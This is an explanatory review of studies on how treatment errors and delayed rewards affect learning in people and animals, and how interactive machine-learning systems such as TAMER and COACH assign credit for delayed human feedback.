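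The break-even rates at 40% and 20% understate the case for clicking, because someone who clicks once every 3 seconds also leaves gaps long enough to earn points for waiting. A more exact method is to compare what a single click loses with what it earns. A click erases the progress made toward the next 2-second interval. That loses at most one whole interval, worth f points on average, while the click itself earns 1 − f. Below 50% fidelity, every click therefore earns more than it loses, whenever it comes. At 60%, a click at a random moment during a long wait erases half an interval on average. It loses 0.3 points and earns 0.4, so even occasional clicking brings a slight gain. At 80%, such a click loses 0.4 points and earns 0.2.

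People who cared only about points would therefore have stopped clicking at 80% fidelity and clicked at 60%, 40% and 20%. The adults did roughly that at 80% and 20%. At 60%, most of them clicked far less instead, and clicking fell by 94% in the median phase, as much as it did without errors. At 40%, the median fall was about 55%, but it varied widely between people.

### Where payoff alone fails to predict

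Although all 11 adults faced the same payoffs, four almost stopped clicking at every level down to 40%, where clicking once per second would have tripled their points. Four others stopped at 60% but not below, and three had gone back to clicking by 60%.

Some participants probably never found out what clicking earned. One clicked once during her first phase at 40% fidelity, and that click earned nothing, as 40% of clicks did at that level. She had no further evidence that the rule had changed. Errors of commission can affect only people who still produce the unwanted behavior.

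People may also have compared their points with what they had earned before. Before each treatment, clicks had earned at most 15 points per minute. During treatment, waiting earned more than that at 60% fidelity (18 per minute) and less at 40% (12 per minute), which matches the point at which the treatment stopped working for most people. The match could be a coincidence, since O'Neill and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation.

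O'Neill and colleagues call their findings tentative. The phases were so short that many ended while clicking was still changing, so the results may show how people first react to a new rule rather than how they eventually behave. A software fault also cut the experiment short for two participants. Only the 20% level differed reliably from full fidelity. The 40% level narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold. The study detected no difference at 60%, but with 11 people this is weak evidence that errors at that level do no harm.

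Surprisingly, there were fewer successes at full fidelity (14 out of 22) than at 80% (17). Full fidelity came first in each session, and the success measure included the time people took to discover the new rule. One participant clicked at her old rate for 3 minutes of her first treatment phase and stopped only in the last 30 seconds. Counting that as a failure makes sense if speed matters, but it is weak evidence of whether the treatment works once someone has understood the rule.

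Two earlier experiments found less, or at least less consistent, tolerance for errors. Foreman and colleagues (2023), whose work O'Neill and colleagues summarize, gave six undergraduates points for every 3 seconds without a click and added misplaced points for clicks. The misplaced points did not affect three students even at 20% fidelity, where one click per second would have earned 48 points a minute and not clicking would have earned 20. For the other three, the treatment failed at 60% fidelity and below.

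Foreman and colleagues switched between full and reduced fidelity every minute, which may have protected some of their participants from the effects of reduced fidelity. In *A comparative analysis of experimental designs for procedural fidelity investigations* (2026), 12 undergraduates experienced differential reinforcement at 100% and 50% fidelity, sometimes in rapid alternation and sometimes in longer blocks. They produced more of the unwanted behavior at 50% in every arrangement. But when the program alternated rapidly without any signal, the difference was smaller, because they produced less unwanted behavior at 50% and more at 100%. A teacher whose fidelity changes unpredictably from minute to minute may therefore get results between those of full and reduced fidelity.

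Hronek and Kestner also used 3-second intervals and tested each error separately. Misplaced points harmed the treatment for 8 of 12 people at 80% or 60% fidelity, and missed points harmed it for 2 of 6. In *Evaluation of Commission and Omission Errors*, Hronek adds that misplaced points often raised clicking above its pre-treatment level, while missed points never did. Misplaced points can have this effect because they can follow any click, so every extra click is another chance of a point. Before treatment, a click could earn a point at most once every 3 seconds, so clicking faster than that gained nothing.

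Misplaced rewards don't always do more harm than missed ones. *Effects of Treatment Integrity Level and Error Type on DRO Efficacy* (O'Neill, 2025) compared the two errors while rewarding the absence of clicks, and found missed points slightly more harmful than misplaced ones and the combination worst. Based on the payoff alone, misplaced points should be more harmful, because missed points never make clicking worthwhile. Perhaps a person who waits and receives nothing concludes that waiting no longer works, and tries the button. The evidence that misplaced rewards are worse is more consistent for treatments that reward an alternative behavior.

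### Is 80% fidelity good enough?

Some researchers, like staff trainers, treat 80% fidelity as good enough. Jones cites a 2008 review by Hagermoser Sanetti and Kratochwill that described fidelity of 80% or more as high and suggested that journals might not publish studies with lower fidelity. Jones and St. Peter (2022) write in *Nominally Acceptable Integrity Failures Negatively Affect Interventions Involving Intermittent Reinforcement* that the good results of differential reinforcement at 80% fidelity may have contributed to this view.

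Those good results came from treatments that were supposed to reward every instance of the alternative behavior. Few teachers can respond to every raised hand for a whole school year. They are more likely to reward only some, such as the first one after five minutes have passed. Jones and St. Peter tested whether 80% fidelity is still enough when the plan is to reward only some instances, in two experiments with four college students each. Jones's dissertation reports the details.

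Students clicked on moving circles, and the program made both kinds of error at a rate of 20%, so any click on the unwanted circle had a 20% chance of earning a point. The three treatments differed in how students were supposed to earn their other points.

| Planned source of points | What it paid at 80% fidelity | What happened to unwanted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Every click on the alternative circle | 0.8 points per click | Low for all eight students |
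| First click on the alternative circle after each second | At most about 0.8 points per second | 4 to 10 times as frequent as when every alternative click could pay |
| Free points, whatever the student did | About 0.8 points per second | Low for two of four students, inconsistent for the other two |

Fidelity was the same in all three treatments, but they differed in how much a student lost by clicking on the unwanted circle. When every alternative click can earn a point, a student who clicks on the unwanted circle gives up a click worth four times as much. When the alternative rewards at most one click a second, extra clicks there earn nothing, and a fast student can spend the spare time on the unwanted circle for 0.2 points a click. When points are free, they arrive whatever the student does, so a student who clicks on the unwanted circle loses nothing and gains a point one time in five.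 Only the first treatment, where an unwanted click lost the student the most, worked consistently.

Rats behaved similarly in an experiment by Rider (1981) that Jones describes. Five rats chose between a lever that gave a reward after a varying number of presses and one that rewarded the first press after a fixed time. They pressed the first lever more, even when Rider had set the second to give rewards more often. A misplaced reward that can follow any shout resembles the lever the rats preferred.

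Individual students were again harder to predict than the average. On the once-a-second schedule, two students soon stopped clicking on the unwanted circle and two kept going. Those two earned no more points overall than the others, and one of them earned the least, probably because moving between the circles took time. Of the two students who had trouble with free points, one clicked on the unwanted circle even when the program made no errors. The other clicked on it 17 times as often at 80% fidelity as at 100%, though the clicking decreased each time.

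Jones also warns that the treatment that worked best delivered the most points, so it may have worked because of the number of points. A better test would deliver the same number of points in every treatment. This distinction may matter little to a teacher, because moving from constant to occasional rewards usually reduces their number as well.

How errors cluster could matter more than how many there are. The computer programs in these experiments made errors at random, but Jones points out that teachers probably make more errors when they are handling several tasks or have just faced a burst of problem behavior. A parent who ignores nine screams and gives in at the tenth has responded correctly 90% of the time, but the child may still learn that ten screams are enough.

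An 80% target is therefore reasonable for a treatment that rewards every instance of an alternative behavior, but too low to rely on for the other treatments. Jones recommends setting a separate minimum for each treatment. Until researchers do, a clinician can at least ask what reward the learner would get for the unwanted behavior at the expected error rate, and what the learner would lose by doing it.

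### Starting at full fidelity

The same error rate does less harm when a period of full treatment comes first. In *Evaluating Treatment Challenges with Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, Vollmer, Roane and colleagues (1999) worked with three people after identifying what rewarded their problem behavior. They first carried out the treatment fully, then deliberately rewarded some problem behavior and left some appropriate behavior unrewarded. All three people improved under the full treatment and continued to favor appropriate behavior after the errors began.

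Hronek and Kestner's finding about order, mentioned earlier, came from people who received misplaced points. Some started at 100% fidelity and went down to 80% and then 60%, while others started at 60% and went up. Each group then went through the levels in the opposite order. In another experiment, lowering fidelity gradually from 100% to 80% to 60% was also less harmful than dropping it straight to 60%.

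The order made no apparent difference when Hronek and Kestner only withheld points. This fits the idea that full treatment protects people by keeping them from discovering that the unwanted behavior still earns points. Someone who has already stopped clicking seldom receives a misplaced point, but someone who experiences the errors first receives several and has a reason to keep clicking. If the program only withholds points, clicking never earns any in either order, so there is nothing to discover. However, six people are too few to rule out a small effect.

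This protection was complete for one of Jones's students. During the free-points treatment at 80% fidelity, the program was set to omit some points and misplace others, but the student experienced only omissions because the unwanted clicks had almost disappeared.

Grey (2026), in *Examining Effects of Fidelity Error Sequence during Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, examined the same question in treatments that reward an alternative behavior and reached a similar conclusion. Treatment delivered badly at first and better later seemed to do more harm than treatment delivered well at first and worse later. This is a problem for clinics, because new staff usually begin badly and improve with practice. Grey recommends focusing training and supervision on the first stage of treatment.

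The same protection probably raised O'Neill and colleagues' success rates, since every session in their experiment began at full fidelity. A family that starts at 60% fidelity might see lower success rates. The experiment's short intervals may also have helped, because people who earn a point after 2 quiet seconds quickly learn that waiting earns points.

The effects of a bad start may not last. In skill teaching, the delays left by earlier errors were inconsistent and usually short. Vollmer and colleagues found that the harm from errors in treatment also reversed quickly once they restored the full treatment, while the benefits of full treatment did not disappear quickly when errors began. All three people in their comparison had started with good treatment, so it doesn't show how quickly someone would recover if their treatment had been faulty from the first day.

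## Late rewards in people and animals

A teacher who rewards every right answer and no wrong ones (a contingency of 1) can still teach badly if the rewards come late. Suppose a boy correctly says "plumber" and the teacher spends six seconds digging through a bag for the toy train he has earned. By the time he gets the train, he may have looked out of the window and begun flapping his hands.

The delay could hurt his learning in three ways. It could weaken the reward, so that the train strengthens the answer less than if it had come immediately. It could reward the hand-flapping, because he was doing that when the train appeared. Or it could leave him unsure what the train was for, since he had named a picture, sat still and looked at the teacher, all within a few seconds.

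Slow learning alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, but each has a different remedy. If the reward has lost strength, a better reward should make up for the wait. If the reward is strengthening other acts instead, keeping the boy from doing anything else while he waits should help. And if he has lost track of what he did, drawing his attention to it at the time should help, even if the train comes no sooner. Researchers have tried all of these remedies, though rarely in the same experiment.

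### Rats and a lever that pays late

In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, Cardinal and Cheung (2005) studied how damage to a brain region affects learning from delayed rewards. Their comparison rats had sham surgery, which left the region intact, so the results from these rats show how delay affects normal animals. Each hungry rat had two levers, one of which did nothing. Every press on the other lever produced a food pellet, immediately for eight rats, after 10 seconds for another eight and after 20 seconds for the remaining eight.

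Over 14 sessions, all three groups of rats learned to press the working lever more than the inactive one. The rats whose rewards were delayed learned more slowly and settled at a lower rate of pressing. In earlier work that Cardinal and Cheung cite, rats learned even with a delay of 32 seconds, or 64 seconds if they already knew the test box.

The delay between a rat's last press and its pellet was often shorter than the programmed delay, since the levers stayed within reach and the rat could press again while the first pellet was on its way. This does no harm, because the later press was also correct. The same is true of a child who repeats "plumber" until the train arrives, but if the child tries "pilot" in the meantime, the train may arrive just after a wrong answer.

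Delay also made the rats press the dead lever slightly more. The effect was irregular in the sham-operated rats, where only the 10-second group clearly differed from the group without a delay. It appeared again in a second experiment with 37 rats that had not yet had surgery. Accidental reward, in which a rat presses the working lever, then the dead one, and then sees a pellet fall, probably doesn't explain the effect. In the sham-operated groups with delays, the last press on the dead lever came on average about three or four minutes before a pellet, so close pairings must have been uncommon. The delay may instead have made the rats less sure which lever worked.

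Cardinal and Cheung leave open why the delayed groups settled at a lower rate of pressing. The rats may never have fully learned that pressing brought food, or they may have valued a late pellet less. Pressing may also have been slower to become a habit.

### Skinner's pigeons

The best-known case for accidental reward comes from an experiment Skinner published in 1948. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) summarizes the experiment and the arguments that followed. Skinner gave pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. The birds developed odd habits, such as bobbing their heads or pecking, which Skinner called superstition. If accidental reward explains these habits, a bird that happened to be bobbing its head when food came would bob more often, making it more likely to be bobbing when the next food came.

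Staddon and Simmelhag repeated Skinner's pigeon experiment in 1971. Their pigeons went through similar sequences of behavior, with one set of acts in the first two thirds of each interval between feedings and another as the next feeding drew near. They found little sign that accidental pairings with food had produced the later acts. They argued that regular feeding brings out what pigeons naturally do around food, which includes pecking. If they were right, Skinner's experiment is poor evidence that a badly timed reward strengthens whatever it follows.

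Accidental reward may still occur. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite experiments in which animals earned three rewards by responding and then kept responding after the rewards no longer depended on it. Because their rewards did depend on their responses at first, as a child's do in a lesson, these animals are probably a closer match for the boy with the train than Skinner's pigeons are.

### Knowing what one caused

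In 1978 Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell what they had caused. A lit key went dark, sometimes because the pigeon had pecked it and sometimes on its own. The pigeon then chose between two side keys, one meaning in effect "I did it" and the other "I didn't". The birds were right 80% to 90% of the time, and they were more likely to choose "I did it" when they had pecked recently. A learner who earns a late reward may therefore make the opposite mistake from the one Skinner described, and treat the reward as unrelated to anything it did.

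Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the test with six pigeons and varied the event the birds had to judge. They were most accurate when a light went out, less accurate after a three-second blackout and least accurate after three seconds of food. Extra training did not remove the difference. Food may disrupt a pigeon's memory of what came just before it, which would be a problem when food is used as a reward in training.

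Delays also make it harder for people to judge what their actions cause. *Human Learning When Reinforcement Is Delayed* (Grindle, 2005) describes a 1992 experiment by Reed in which people pressed a space bar and rated how far their presses caused a triangle to light up on a screen. The program made 75% of presses light the triangle. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average rating was 90 when the triangle lit up immediately and 20 when it lit up 5 seconds late. The rating rose to 50 when a row of Xs filled the delay.

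Delay can also make people believe in rules that don't exist. In one experiment, whose abstract is reprinted on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, ten people could earn a point by responding once and then not responding for 10 or 20 seconds. They had 75 minutes, and the experimenters asked them throughout what they thought earned the points. Only a minority showed convincing signs of having learned. All ten, including those who did learn, described rules that the experimenters had never set.

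### Late rewards in lessons

This confusion is less of a problem in most lessons, because the teacher has just asked a question and the child knows to answer it. Delayed rewards still slow many children down. In *Discrimination acquisition in children with developmental disabilities under immediate and delayed reinforcement* (2012), Sy and Vollmer taught learners to choose correctly between two alternatives, rewarding them immediately or after 20, 30 or 40 seconds. Most learned with immediate rewards, but delays slowed or prevented learning for some.

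A late reward also lengthens the gap between trials, which could itself have caused the failures. Sy and Vollmer tested this by giving immediate rewards with either no gap or 30 seconds between trials. The results suggested that longer gaps could not account for the failures.

Other researchers have tried shorter delays, closer to the time it takes to find a toy. Majdalany, Wilder and colleagues taught children with autism to name countries by their shapes (*The effect of brief delays to reinforcement on the acquisition of tacts*, 2016). A "tact" is roughly a naming response. Yang varied the delay from trial to trial, as a busy teacher might (*Effect of Variable Delays to Reinforcement on Skill Acquisition of Tacts*, 2023), and published a journal version with colleagues in 2024. Heaney worked with six autistic learners (*Delayed reinforcement vs immediate reinforcement*, 2024).

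| Study | Delays compared with immediate reward | Learners | Learned more efficiently with immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majdalany and colleagues | 6 and 12 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| Yang | 4 to 8 and 10 to 14 seconds, varying | 3 | 2 |
| Heaney | 8 and 16 seconds | 6 | 4 |

Delay hindered 8 of these 12 learners and did no clear harm to the other 4. The two smaller studies are weak evidence by themselves. If delay made no difference, each child would still learn quickest with immediate rewards one time in three, and at least four of six children would do so about one time in ten. Heaney's results make chance a less likely explanation, as does an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2016), *Effect of delayed reinforcement on skill acquisition during discrete-trial instruction*. Two children with autism in that experiment learned the skills taught with immediate rewards, and delayed rewards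 made teaching less efficient and less effective.

Heaney then tested whether a better reward could make up for the wait, using three of the learners whom delay had slowed. They learned most efficiently with delayed high-quality rewards, less efficiently with immediate low-quality rewards, and least efficiently with delayed low-quality rewards. In monthly checks, all three still had the skills taught with delayed high-quality rewards, but their memory for the other skills varied. These results are what one would expect if delay weakens a reward, but they don't rule out the other explanations, because a child who badly wants the reward may also sit still and keep thinking about the answer.

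### Who can wait

Grindle reviews several older experiments that suggest the harm depends on what learners do while they wait. Ramey and Ourth (1971) gave babies aged 3, 6 and 9 months social rewards, such as "good baby", for making sounds. The babies made many more sounds when the reward was immediate, but no more than before when it came 3 or 6 seconds late.

Brackbill and Kappy (1962), by contrast, found no significant difference between delays of 0, 5 and 10 seconds when children learned which picture of each pair was right. The children had to call out the name of the picture they chose, and Brackbill and Kappy suspected that they kept repeating it silently until the reward came. In an experiment by Erickson and Lipsitt (1960), children were told to watch for a red light throughout the delay, and the delay did not slow their learning either. Having something to do while they waited may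 have kept the reward from reinforcing other acts.

Language may make waiting much easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, since rats have none and still learn with delays of 20 seconds or more. Boersma taught 56 people rules of symbolic logic and found that an 8-second delay in feedback had no significant effect. The learners spent longer studying the right answers when feedback came late, which could have offset some of the harm from the delay.

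Delay was even useful in *Do I Have to Be Good All Day?*, an experiment with seven preschool children. The children earned rewards for their behavior in one classroom setting but not in a second. When the reward came early, they behaved well only in the first setting, but when it came at the end of the school day, their good behavior extended to the second.

Perhaps the children with the late reward could no longer tell which part of the day had earned it, so they behaved well all day. A teacher who wants a child to behave well everywhere may welcome that uncertainty, but it hinders a child who has to learn which picture shows a plumber and which shows a pilot.

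### Cueing and marking

If the reward can't come sooner, a teacher can give an immediate signal. In one method, cueing (Grindle's term is "cue value"), the teacher gives a signal such as "Good!" only after right answers and repeats it when the reward arrives. The signal should become a small reward itself. The child also learns immediately that the answer was right.

This depends on the child caring about the signal. Grindle reports that in the 1960s Lovaas and colleagues paired the word "good" with food several hundred times for two children with autism, but the word had no effect on what the children did. It began to work as a reward only after the researchers taught the children to walk over for food whenever they heard it.

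Marking uses the same signal after every answer, right or wrong. For example, a teacher might say "Look!" and point to the card the child has just chosen. If this signal worked as a reward, it would strengthen mistakes as much as right answers. So if marking speeds up learning, part of the harm from delaying a reward must come from something other than the reward being weaker, such as the child losing track of the choice.

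Marking works in rats at least some of the time. Williams (1994) trained rats to press a lever for food that came 30 seconds later. A light that came on for the first 5 seconds of the delay helped them learn. Rats that also saw the light just before the food learned better still, but their lead had disappeared by the tenth session. An earlier experiment by Williams, with delays of 3 to 12 seconds, had found no benefit from marking. Grindle points out that the earlier experiment used the same tone as both cue and marker, which may have made its meaning unclear to the rats.

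Behaviorist Book Club also reprints the abstract of an experiment in which rats broke a light beam to get delayed food. They learned to do this with or without a tone immediately after the response, but the tone made learning easier. The tone followed only the response that led to food, so it could have worked as a cue, a marker or both.

### Five seconds with children

Grindle and Remington (2002) compared cueing and marking with three children with autism, aged 4, 5 and 8, who were learning to touch the right photograph of a toy when the teacher named it. Rewards for unprompted right answers came 5 seconds late. In the cueing lessons, a red light and a tone followed each right answer and came on again with the reward. In the marking lessons, a green light and a buzzer followed every answer. The three children needed 72, 109 and 72 trials to learn their first three toy names with cueing,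 and 314, 253 and 123 with marking.

Cueing may have done better for reasons other than the methods themselves. All three children came from a school that taught by discrete trials, where they were used to signals for right answers only. The marking light also stood at the corner of the table, away from the cards. No child had lessons with a delay and no signal, so the experiment could not show whether marking was any better than giving no signal.

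Grindle and Remington dealt with these problems in a follow-up, *Teaching children with autism using conditioned cue value* (2004). Five children who were new to discrete trials learned to match printed words to pictures. The teacher used ordinary phrases, such as "Good!" as a cue in one kind of lesson and "Look!" with a pointing finger as a marker in another. In a third kind, the teacher gave no signal during the 5-second wait. Grindle's thesis gives the number of trials each child needed to learn the first three words.

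| Child | No signal | Cueing | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | 245 | 92 | 145 |
| Robby | 98 | 47 | 42 |
| Dave | 616 | 379 | 301 |
| Jake | 502 | 332 | 279 |
| Teddy | 454 | 279 | 257 |

Every child needed at least one and a half times as many trials without a signal as with either kind of signal. For four of the five children, marking worked at least as well as cueing, although the marking signal, "Look!", did not indicate whether they were right.

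The teacher could have revealed which answers were right by saying "Look!" more warmly after them. To check, Grindle had two observers listen to pairs of recordings from four of the children's lessons and guess which "Look!" had followed a right answer. They guessed correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. Tone of voice is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the children might still have picked up cues from the teacher's face.

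Grindle suggests that marking helps most when a child is easily distracted. Dave, Jake and Teddy often had trouble concentrating and did well with marking, while Luke, who was more attentive, did better with cueing. This is plausible, but Grindle did not measure attention and studied only five children. Faster learning also did not always mean better memory. A month later, Dave and Teddy remembered most from the marking lessons, Luke from the cueing lessons, and Jake and Robby from the lessons with no signal.

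In a third experiment, *Teaching children with autism when reward delayed* (2005), Grindle and Remington tried a marker that came before the answer. Three children were learning to recognize emotions in photographs. In some lessons they turned the cards face up before choosing, and in others the teacher said "Look!" and pointed after the choice. To learn five emotions, the children needed 132, 158 and 200 trials with no marker; 91, 97 and 152 with "Look!"; and 82, 90 and 121 when they turned the cards over.

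A marker that comes before the choice can't remind a child which card he chose. So marking probably works at least partly by getting children to look at the cards properly, and it might provide some of the same benefit even when rewards are immediate. Neither follow-up included lessons with immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the harm from a 5-second delay the signals removed.

### Students who talk to themselves

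Grindle did include immediate feedback in experiments with university students, who learned which photographs of faces went together. After each choice, the word "CORRECT" or "WRONG" appeared on the screen, either at once or after 5 seconds. The students who saw it at once then waited 5 seconds for the next trial, so trials took equally long in both groups.

In one of these experiments, with 42 students, late feedback did not slow learning. The delayed group needed 87 trials on average, and the immediate group needed 129. Students had given the faces names, often after someone they knew or a feature such as big ears, and those who used more names tended to learn faster. Grindle concluded that using words helped the students learn despite the delay.

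To stop this, Grindle had another 60 students count backwards aloud in threes during the 5 seconds. The delayed group needed 162 trials and the immediate group 126. Groups that received a marker or a cue before they started counting needed 123 and 126, so an immediate signal seems to have removed the harm from the delay.

These averages include students who had not learned all the pairs when the session ended, after at most 45 minutes. Only 7 of 15 students succeeded in each group, delayed and immediate, so delay slowed learning without making failure more common. Counting made the task hard for everyone. Still, the students' tolerance for delay evidently depended on having their minds free during the wait. Even in a quiet room, a child with little language may be in much the same position as the students who had to count.

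### Late feedback or wrong feedback

One study directly compared the effects of feedback accuracy and timing on undergraduates learning the names of shapes in a computer matching task. The feedback was accurate 100%, 80% or 20% of the time. Some students received it after every trial and others after each block of 25. Accuracy affected their performance significantly more than timing did.

That result depends partly on how much the experimenters changed each variable. Feedback that is 20% accurate is worse than no feedback for anyone who believes it. Waiting until the end of a block for feedback is a smaller problem, because the feedback still indicates the right names. A smaller drop in accuracy, say from 100% to 95%, might well matter less than the same wait.

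It also matters that these learners were adults who already knew what feedback was for, and that they were learning names, which they could rehearse in words. Rehearsal also helped Grindle's students cope with late feedback until they had to count, while the babies in Ramey and Ourth's experiment got no benefit from a reward that came 3 seconds late. The result therefore doesn't justify delaying feedback for young children, or for anyone whose attention is elsewhere during the wait.

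For adults with a verbal task, it does suggest that a teacher who is unsure of an answer should check it before responding, even if this delays the response a little. With a distractible child, the teacher may not have to choose between responding quickly and checking first. The teacher can say "Look!" at once, whether the answer is right or wrong, and then take a few seconds to check it.

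## Late rewards in machines taught by people

A program can store every act along with its time, so it can still have a record of what it did when a reward arrives late. But the record doesn't show which act the person meant to reward. In a fast game, the person may have meant any of several acts.

### Sharing one key press among recent acts

Knox and Stone judged that trainers can respond to single acts when several seconds separate them, but not when an agent acts several times a second. In Tetris their agent made less than one move per second, so TAMER attached each of the trainer's key presses to the latest move. In their other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two steep hills until it has enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each act separately.

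For fast tasks like this, TAMER treats the trainer's delay as a matter of probability. Let f(x) be the probability density of a person responding x seconds after the act they have in mind. Count time backwards from the key press, so that act i started tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The credit for act i is the probability that the person was responding to something in that interval:

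cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits for the recent acts add up to 1. TAMER represents each act as a list of numbers, called features, and takes an average of the recent acts' features, weighted by credit. It then learns from the press as usual, but with this average in place of a single act's features, so its predictions change most for the acts with the most credit.

Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds, and people reward an act 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after it happens, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a person presses the reward button just as an act ends, that act gets no credit, because it filled the last 0.2 seconds and is too recent for anyone to have responded to. The three acts before it each cover a third of the 0.6-second range, so each gets a credit of 1/3. Older acts get none. If the person presses the button halfway through an act, the four acts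 before it get credits of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

At least two thirds of every reward therefore goes to acts the person did not mean to reward. Repetition corrects much of this error. Over many presses, the right act in this example gets 3/9 of the credit on average, the acts just before and after it get 2/9 each, and the acts two steps away get 1/9 each. If the neighboring acts vary from one press to the next, their credit is spread over many different acts while the right act's credit accumulates. But if the agent turns left after every jump, a trainer who rewards jumping also gives the left turn two thirds as much credit as the jump.

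People often press more than once. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a museum study in which visitors aged 6 to 72 used TAMER to train a Super Mario character. This version of TAMER adds up the credit from all the presses. In the example above, two presses 0.2 seconds apart would give four successive acts credits of 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so a quick burst of approval gives the most credit to the acts in the middle.

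### When the assumed delay is wrong

All of this depends on f(x) accurately describing the actual trainer. In the table, the assumed delay stays at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds while the real delay changes, and each press arrives at the end of an act. The shares are averages over many presses.

| Person's real delay | Credit to earlier acts | Credit to the right act | Credit to later acts | Act with the most credit |
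|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 33% | 33% | 33% | The right one |
| 0.4 to 1.0 seconds | 11% | 22% | 67% | The next one |
| 0.6 to 1.2 seconds | 0% | 11% | 89% | The second one after |
| 0.8 to 1.4 seconds | 0% | 0% | 100% | The third one after |

If the program assumes a delay that is too short by 0.2 seconds, the length of one act, it gives the next act more credit than the one the person meant to reward. More training doesn't fix this, because the error is always in the same direction. Assuming too long a delay gives the credit to earlier acts, which is probably less harmful because the acts leading up to a good move are often part of doing it well.

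A late train might teach the boy less because it has lost some of its value. In TAMER, a late reward loses no value, since the credits add up to 1 however slow the person is. A stronger reward, which helped Heaney's learners, would therefore only strengthen the wrong acts more.

No single delay is right for every judgment. Knox and Stone ruled out responses faster than 0.2 seconds based on Hockley's measurements of how long people take to search a display. Those times increased with the complexity of the display, and a trainer will likewise need longer to judge a subtle mistake than a crash. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for all 19 trainers. The cars did well, but Knox and Stone did not compare them with cars trained under a different assumption, so the experiment doesn't show how much the credit formula helped.

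In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) made the simpler assumption that everyone's ratings lag by the same constant delay. Fifty adults rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the program shifted all the ratings by that delay. This is reasonable while a rating changes slowly, because a rating slightly misplaced in time is still nearly right. It is riskier when the agent suddenly does something very good or very bad.

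Another approach is to read a person's reaction from electrodes on the scalp instead of waiting for a key press. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews such systems. When people see an error, their brain activity shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. These peaks come earlier than most key presses, but other brain activity overlaps with them, so a program that gets the timing right may still misclassify the reaction.

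### Eligibility traces

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, dealt with delay differently in their system, COACH. It uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent acts in which older acts gradually fade. Let π be the probability that the agent chooses a given act, and θ the adjustable settings that determine it. At every step the program updates the trace e, and then uses any feedback f to change the settings:

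e ← λe + ∇log π

θ ← θ + αfe

The term ∇log π is the change in settings that would make an action more likely, and α controls the size of each update. The number λ, slightly below 1, sets how quickly old actions fade from the trace. The program adds each action to the trace only after a fixed delay, to allow for the person's reaction time.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set the fixed delay to six steps, about 0.2 seconds, and used a λ of 0.95 for ordinary feedback. With these settings, an action taken 0.8 seconds before the trainer's button press gets about 40% of the weight of one taken 0.2 seconds before it. If the trainer takes 1.2 seconds to respond, the action they meant to reward still gets 21%, whereas in the TAMER example it might get nothing. But the most recent action in the trace always gets the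 most weight, so a slow trainer still strengthens later actions more than the intended one.

The trainer also had a stronger reward with a λ of 0.9999, under which an act from a minute earlier keeps 83% of its weight, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of acts. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave the strong reward. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to follow.

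COACH learned all five behaviors that MacGlashan and colleagues tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER, with an assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned three. It failed the cylinder task, as they had expected, because it can't reward a long series of acts. Its other failure had more to do with new feedback overwriting what it had learned earlier. The only trainer had helped design COACH and knew how to use it well, so the comparison is better evidence of what traces make possible than of how much they would help an ordinary user.

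A reward can also be late because the benefit of the act takes time to appear. Shah, Halpern and colleagues studied this kind of delay mathematically in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). They considered three trainers: one who rewards only the immediate result of an act, one who says whether the act was correct, and one who says whether it was better than the agent's usual behavior.

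Shah and colleagues proved that a variant called E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback. Its behavior eventually settles, though possibly on a solution that is better only than similar ones. Its trace keeps its full strength throughout an episode (one attempt at the task), but feedback counts for less the later in the episode it comes, by a factor of γ per step. In total, the updates strengthen each act by the discounted sum of all the feedback that follows it. A trainer who rewards only immediate results can therefore still teach an act whose benefit comes later.

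The original COACH has no such discount, and Shah and colleagues give an example where this matters. Going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.6, but COACH always goes left because it behaves as if γ were 1.

TAMER chooses actions by predicted approval alone. This works if the trainer has already taken the future into account, as a trainer who says "correct" has. In a simulated grid, TAMER did badly with the trainer who rewarded only immediate results. Shah and colleagues used the 2008 version of TAMER, which has no distribution of delays, and they assumed in their proofs that feedback arrives on time. Their results therefore don't show how well either system works with a slow trainer.

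### What slowness costs

Two papers from 2026 varied the timing. One of them, *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76% on a navigation task when the program linked feedback to actions within windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. A longer window may help, but with only five training runs per setting, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found clearer harm from delay in a different kind of teaching. A supervisor takes the controls when the agent goes wrong, and the agent learns by imitating the correction rather than from rewards. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, the supervisor was another program, which took over once the agent's recent errors added up to a set threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover.

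| Takeovers | Average score | Early endings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| Late | 3,343 | 6.69 |

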